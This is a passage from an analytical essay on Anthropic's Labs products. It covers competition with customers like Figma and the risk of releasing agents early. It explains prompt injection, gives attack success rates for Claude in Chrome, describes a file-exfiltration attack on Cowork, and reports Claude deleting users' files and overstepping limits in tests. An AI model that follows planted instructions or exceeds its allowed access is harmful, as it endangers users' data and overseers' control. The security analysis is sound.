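Anthropic would also lose little revenue if a single customer left in anger. Figma's direct costs in the second quarter were $60.5 million, including expenses unrelated to Anthropic. Even if all of that money had gone to Anthropic, it would have been about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue for those months. The greater danger is that hundreds of other companies will respond to Figma's experience by spreading their spending among several model makers. Many would do this anyway to get better prices, so any damage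 from Claude Design would be hard to measure.

Investors disagree about how badly Figma will suffer. According to Jadeja, six analysts recommend buying its shares and nine recommend holding them, and the investment firm Atreides Management bought 12.8 million shares in the third quarter, about 2.4% of the company. Investors are much more pessimistic about Adobe, the older design company, whose shares trade at about eight times expected yearly earnings per share, compared with 38 times for Figma.

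### What happened on other platforms

Researchers have studied similar conflicts at companies that compete with businesses that depend on their platforms. *Competing with Complementors* (Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu, 2018) followed more than 160,000 products that independent sellers offered on Amazon. Within ten months, Amazon had begun selling about 3% of them itself. It tended to pick already successful products and avoid those that took sellers a lot of effort to grow.

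Zhu and Liu then compared these products with similar ones that Amazon had left alone. Shoppers benefited from lower shipping costs when Amazon entered, and demand for the products rose. But the sellers it competed with became less interested in expanding on Amazon. The study supports the first part of the objection, that a platform owner learns from its partners' success which markets to enter. It is weaker evidence about innovation, because many of the sellers resold goods that other companies had designed.

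Two studies of Google's Android phone system looked at innovation directly and reached opposite conclusions. Wen Wen and Feng Zhu (2019), in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, compared apps in markets that Google threatened to enter with apps it didn't threaten, before and after the threat arose. Developers of the threatened apps put less work into improving them and raised their prices. Both effects grew once Google actually entered. Some developers kept innovating by moving their effort to new apps or to ones that Google's plans didn't affect. Wen and Zhu suggest that this shift may have reduced waste, because many of the threatened apps had almost the same features.

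Jens Foerderer and three colleagues studied the 2015 launch of Google Photos in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (2018). They tracked 6,620 apps and compared photography apps with similar apps in other categories. After the launch, the photography apps became 9.6% more likely to receive a major update. The researchers found little sign that developers were racing to keep up with Google. They concluded that the launch had made users more interested in photography apps generally, which gave developers a reason to improve them. Larger developers with a wider range of apps responded most.

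The findings probably differ because Google's product had a different relationship to the apps in each study. Google Photos mainly stores and organizes pictures, and someone who has just organized thousands of pictures may well want an app for editing them. Wen and Zhu studied apps that did much the same thing as Google's, so a user who had Google's version had less need for another. The launch that Foerderer and colleagues studied also attracted a lot of publicity. A new product in a less exciting category would bring its competitors little extra attention.

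Claude Design resembles both cases. It can bring new people to design, some of whom may later want a more precise tool, but it also makes the same prototypes that people make in Figma. Figma is a large company, and so far it has behaved more like the photography developers. It has released many new features since April and has given customers more for the same price, while Wen and Zhu's developers raised their prices. But Figma had other reasons to do this, since every design company is under pressure to add AI. A start-up whose only product is one feature built on Claude would probably behave more like Wen and Zhu's developers.

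Anthropic also has less power than Amazon or Google had. A seller who leaves Amazon loses access to Amazon's shoppers, and an Android developer can't easily move its users to another platform. A software company that stops buying Claude keeps its own customers and can buy a model from OpenAI or Google. Switching protects a company from being overcharged but not from competition, since Claude Design will compete with Figma whichever models Figma uses.

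### Krieger's remarks on consumer products

Anthropic may also start competing with companies that serve consumers. At a company conference in San Francisco in May 2026, Krieger said that Anthropic had been assigning employees since late 2025 to improve how Claude handles personal questions about subjects such as health, travel and recipes. He said the company was working on the chatbot's "quality, polish and performance", including how quickly someone can ask a question after opening the mobile app, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Is Making Claude Chatbot More Appealing to Consumers* (2026).

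Krieger was describing improvements to Claude, not a Labs product, and the work had begun before he joined Labs. These improvements compete most directly with other chatbots, such as ChatGPT, whose makers are not Anthropic's customers. But a person who plans a trip with Claude may visit a travel site less often, and that site may be paying for Claude to answer its customers' questions. The personal finance service that Anthropic added in November raises the same problem for companies that sell budgeting apps.

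Closing Labs would therefore not remove the conflict. Anthropic would still sell both models and finished products, and the Cowork plug-ins, which alarmed investors in software companies, were not a new Labs product. Labs does make the conflict harder for customers to predict, because it looks for uses of Claude that nobody has tried to sell yet and can have a product ready within weeks. Figma had worked with Anthropic on a feature only two months before Claude Design came out.

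## The objection that Labs releases unfinished agents too early

Critics worry that research previews expose users to undiscovered faults in agents that work on their own files and accounts. These users face a more immediate risk than software companies that dislike competing with Anthropic, since those companies can buy models elsewhere. Critics also worry that when the products succeed, the revenue helps pay for a race in AI development that Anthropic itself calls dangerous.

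Most of the evidence about early faults comes from Claude in Chrome and Cowork, for which Labs shares credit with other teams. Mistakes in Claude Design's prototypes and slides are usually easier to notice and undo.

### How prompt injection works

A prompt injection is text that someone plants in a web page, email or document so that an AI agent will mistake it for instructions. The user often can't see the text. Most software keeps commands separate from data, but a language model like Claude receives the user's request and the page it is reading together as text, and has to work out which words to obey. If it gets this wrong, the attacker can use whatever access the user has given the agent.

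Browser agents are especially exposed. Anthropic explained in November 2025 that any page, advertisement or embedded document could contain an attack, and that a browser agent can do many things an attacker might want, such as filling in forms and downloading files. Claude in Chrome also uses the accounts its user has already logged in to.

### The published rates for Claude in Chrome

Anthropic began testing Claude in Chrome with 1,000 Max subscribers in August 2025. It had first tested the agent internally on 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Without new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude deleted a user's emails without asking for confirmation. Anthropic then gave Claude better instructions about sensitive data, blocked some categories of website and began adding filters for suspicious text. Together, these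 changes cut the rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such an agent should be released without completely reliable protection. But the tests used an autonomous mode, in which Claude takes most actions without asking, and Anthropic did not recommend that mode to users. People who checked each action were probably safer. The tests also covered about 123 cases, so the true rate for attacks of this kind could have been from roughly 6% to 17%.

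Anthropic has since changed both its safeguards and its tests, so the later figures don't form a single series.

| Published | Model | Test | Before added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per setting | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026 | Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7% (November 2025 safeguards) |
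| 2026 | Opus 5 | Same stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0% |

The November test was much larger, with about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each figure. The older Sonnet 4 model failed 10.7% of the time with the pilot's safeguards and 2.0% with the new ones. Switching to Opus 4.5 lowered the rate further, to 1.4%, so most of the improvement came from the better safeguards. Anthropic felt confident enough to offer the extension to all Max subscribers.

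The 2026 results make the 1.4% look less reassuring. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that stronger attacks, supplied by professional testers, succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, even with the best safeguards available in November. The two tests used somewhat different settings, so the twelvefold difference is only approximate. But Max subscribers in November were evidently much less safe against a skilled attacker than the published figure suggested.

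The newest models do far better. With current safeguards, none of the stronger attacks worked against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% worked against Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it included.

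The Decoder reported that Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 scenarios of a browser test, but that result applies only to the attacks in the test. An agent that fails in 1% of scenarios would still pass all 129 about 27% of the time (0.99^129). In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

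### Why a 1% success rate still matters

When Anthropic published the November figures, it wrote that even a 1% rate "represents meaningful risk". Attackers can easily try again. If each attack has a 1% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks on an agent succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.3%, the latest figure for Fable 5, it is about 26%.

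The number of successful attacks also grows with the number of users. If a million people each encounter one attack in a year, a 1% success rate means about 10,000 successful attacks, and a 0.3% rate means about 3,000. An attacker can plant the same text wherever agents are likely to read it, without needing to reach a particular person.

Repeated attacks are not independent, because a defense that stops one version of an attack often stops similar ones. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), attacks on Opus 4.7 in one Gray Swan test succeeded about 0.1% of the time on the first attempt and 5–6% of the time within 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had exactly a 0.1% chance of success, the rate within 100 attempts would be 9.5%. Rounding may explain part of the difference, but attackers were still dozens of times more likely to succeed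 within 100 attempts than on the first.

These figures measure what happens when someone attacks the agent, not the chance that an ordinary task goes wrong. Most web pages contain no attack. How often Claude's users encounter one matters as much as how often attacks succeed, and Anthropic has not published that number.

### Cowork's first weeks

Anthropic warned Cowork's first users, all Max subscribers, that unclear instructions could lead Claude to take "destructive actions" such as deleting files, as SmarterX's *Anthropic Just Launched Claude Cowork. It's Already Raising Red Flags* noted.

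Two days after the launch, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated that hidden instructions in a document could make Cowork send a user's confidential files to an attacker without asking permission. PromptArmor did not report any actual theft. The attack worked even against Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

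The flaw predated Cowork, and security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported it in another Claude product. The Decoder says the product was the Claude.ai chat service, while Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) names Claude Code and dates the discovery to October 2025. Anthropic had acknowledged the problem but allegedly never fixed it.

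By 16 January Anthropic was updating Cowork to fix a flaw that outsiders had made public, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026). On the same day, with the repair still unfinished, it gave many more people access by opening Cowork to subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan.

Cowork runs Claude's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access only the folders its user has chosen. It also limits which internet services that code can contact. The virtual machine worked as intended, but the limits on internet traffic were too loose. Anthropic fixed this by adding a check that allows requests to its own service only if they belong to the user's current session. Anthropic noted that the isolation software it had taken from others had been dependable, and that its own engineers had built the part that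 failed.

Some users lost files without any attacker. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had added deletion protection by 24 January, after one user accidentally removed files. Cowork now needs explicit permission before permanently deleting anything, according to Anthropic's safety guide.

A more serious accident followed in early February. A venture capitalist named Davidov asked Cowork to organize his wife's desktop and allowed it to delete temporary office files. It deleted a folder of about 15,000 family photos taken over 15 years, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The photos bypassed the computer's trash folder, and ordinary recovery tools failed. Apple support pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he got the photos back.

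Permission requests offer limited protection against this kind of accident. Davidov had agreed to a different deletion, and he believed Claude had been trying to rename the folder. A request helps only if the software detects that a command will delete something and the user understands exactly what it will delete.

Accidental deletion was still a problem nine months later. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude recovered them through Dropbox, so in both cases another company's backup saved the files.

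### Anthropic's case for learning from real use

Anthropic defends early releases by saying it can't find every fault on its own. When it launched the Chrome pilot, it argued that internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit or the attacks they encounter. A small group of willing users would reveal some of these, and Anthropic could then improve Claude and its filters before giving more people access. Other companies were already releasing browser agents, so waiting would not have kept such agents from the public.

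The argument depends on access growing no faster than safety, and Claude in Chrome fits that fairly well. Anthropic started with 1,000 people and admitted all Max subscribers about three months later, once the measured attack rate had fallen sharply. Cowork is a poor fit because Anthropic widened access after four days, while the most serious known flaw was still unfixed. Four days was probably also too short to learn much from the first users.

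Anthropic also relies on warnings. Its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* strongly advises against using the extension for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data, and says users remain responsible for everything Claude does in their browser. But the announcement of general availability promotes the extension for internal dashboards and vendor portals, which often hold sensitive company data. Someone who followed all the safety advice would have to avoid much of what Anthropic promotes the extension for.

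Permission requests turned out to be a weaker safeguard than they look. Claude Code originally asked for permission before each risky step, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw, and that this began within weeks of launch. The company responded by confining Claude Code to a restricted part of the computer, which cut the number of requests by 84%.

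Anthropic later let software make many of these decisions. Claude Code's "auto mode" checks each action and stops about 83% of those that go beyond what the user wanted. Claude in Chrome now uses the same mechanism by default, though users can switch it off. This may well be safer than a tired person clicking "allow", but users see less of what the agent is doing.

Isolation is the strongest of these protections because it works even when the model and the user both make mistakes. It suits Cowork better than Claude in Chrome, since Cowork can work in one folder. Everything in that folder is still at risk, so if Davidov shared his whole desktop, isolation would not have protected his photos. A browser agent is useful mainly because it can act in the user's accounts, which it couldn't do if Anthropic isolated it from them.

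### Who found the faults

If limited release works as Anthropic describes, early users should reveal faults that its own tests could not. The record is mixed.

| Fault | When it came to light | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome followed planted instructions | Before the pilot | Anthropic's testers |
| Cowork could send a user's files to an attacker | Before launch, in an older product, and again two days after launch | Outside security researchers |
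| Cowork deleted the wrong files | Anthropic warned of the risk at launch, and users lost files within weeks | Anthropic and users |
| Companies' security software couldn't see inside Cowork | When companies evaluated it | Customers' security teams |
| Claude Code ran a project's code before the user had agreed to trust it | After release | People who reported it to Anthropic |
| Claude Code users approved requests without much thought | Within weeks of release | Anthropic, from usage data |
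| Claude Code sent out secret credentials when an employee pasted in a harmful prompt | About a year after the preview | Anthropic's internal testers |

Anthropic's argument is most convincing for the approval problem. Testers who know they are looking for faults read permission requests carefully, so only ordinary use could show how quickly people stop. The complaint about security software also came from real customers. Many companies monitor their computers for signs of an attack, but the virtual machine that contains Claude hides Claude's activity from that monitoring. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring.

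The file-theft flaw is evidence against Anthropic. The company didn't need Cowork's users to discover it, because Rehberger had reported it before Cowork had any. The Decoder questioned whether Anthropic had given security enough attention while building Cowork so quickly, but the short schedule can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic had had months to fix the flaw in its older product. A closed test with two or three security firms would probably also have caught it without exposing anyone's files, since PromptArmor needed only two days to find it.

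The credentials test shows that Anthropic can find serious problems itself. In February 2026, one of its researchers tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude followed it in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Filters that look for instructions from someone other than the user don't help much when the user pastes those instructions in, so Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent can reach would have stopped the attack. But Claude Code had been generally available for about nine months by then, and Anthropic could have run the same test before releasing it.

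This record probably makes Anthropic's own testing look worse than it is. Companies seldom publish the faults they fix before launch, while outside researchers have good reason to publicize what they find. Anthropic has also been unusually open about the faults it missed. Willison (2026), who had strongly criticized the Chrome pilot, called Anthropic's account of how it isolates Claude "fantastic" because companies rarely document such methods well enough for outsiders to judge them.

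In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had sometimes overstepped during tests and internal work. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and had found ways around restrictions on data that required payment or a login token. The cases had minimal effects and did not involve Labs products. But nobody had tricked Claude into these actions, so a low rate of successful prompt injections is weak evidence of how often an agent will overstep by itself. A more capable agent may make fewer careless errors but still be better at finding ways around limits.

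### The race that products help to finance

The worry about the race concerns Anthropic as a whole. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that can improve itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organizers also criticize the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and they numbered more than 1,000 by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

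Dario Amodei agrees that AI development needs to slow down, but he opposes a general pause and wants the law to set the pace for every leading company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. He would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

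Anthropic has sometimes slowed down without a law requiring it to. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company then paused some training and some tests of unreleased models, and repeated its call for pacing across the industry, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The pauses were temporary and followed specific failures, so they don't answer the critics' complaint that Anthropic keeps racing between them.

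Labs contributes to the race, though neither the statement nor Amodei's proposal is chiefly about Labs. Claude Code brings in billions of dollars that Anthropic can spend on stronger models, and Labs tells researchers what the current models can't yet do. Closing the team would make little immediate difference, because the established products would keep earning money and Anthropic has raised far more from investors than it needs to continue.

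Amodei's proposed law would also do little to help someone like Davidov, because it targets the training and testing of the most powerful models. Cowork's early faults came largely from the software around a model that Anthropic had already released.
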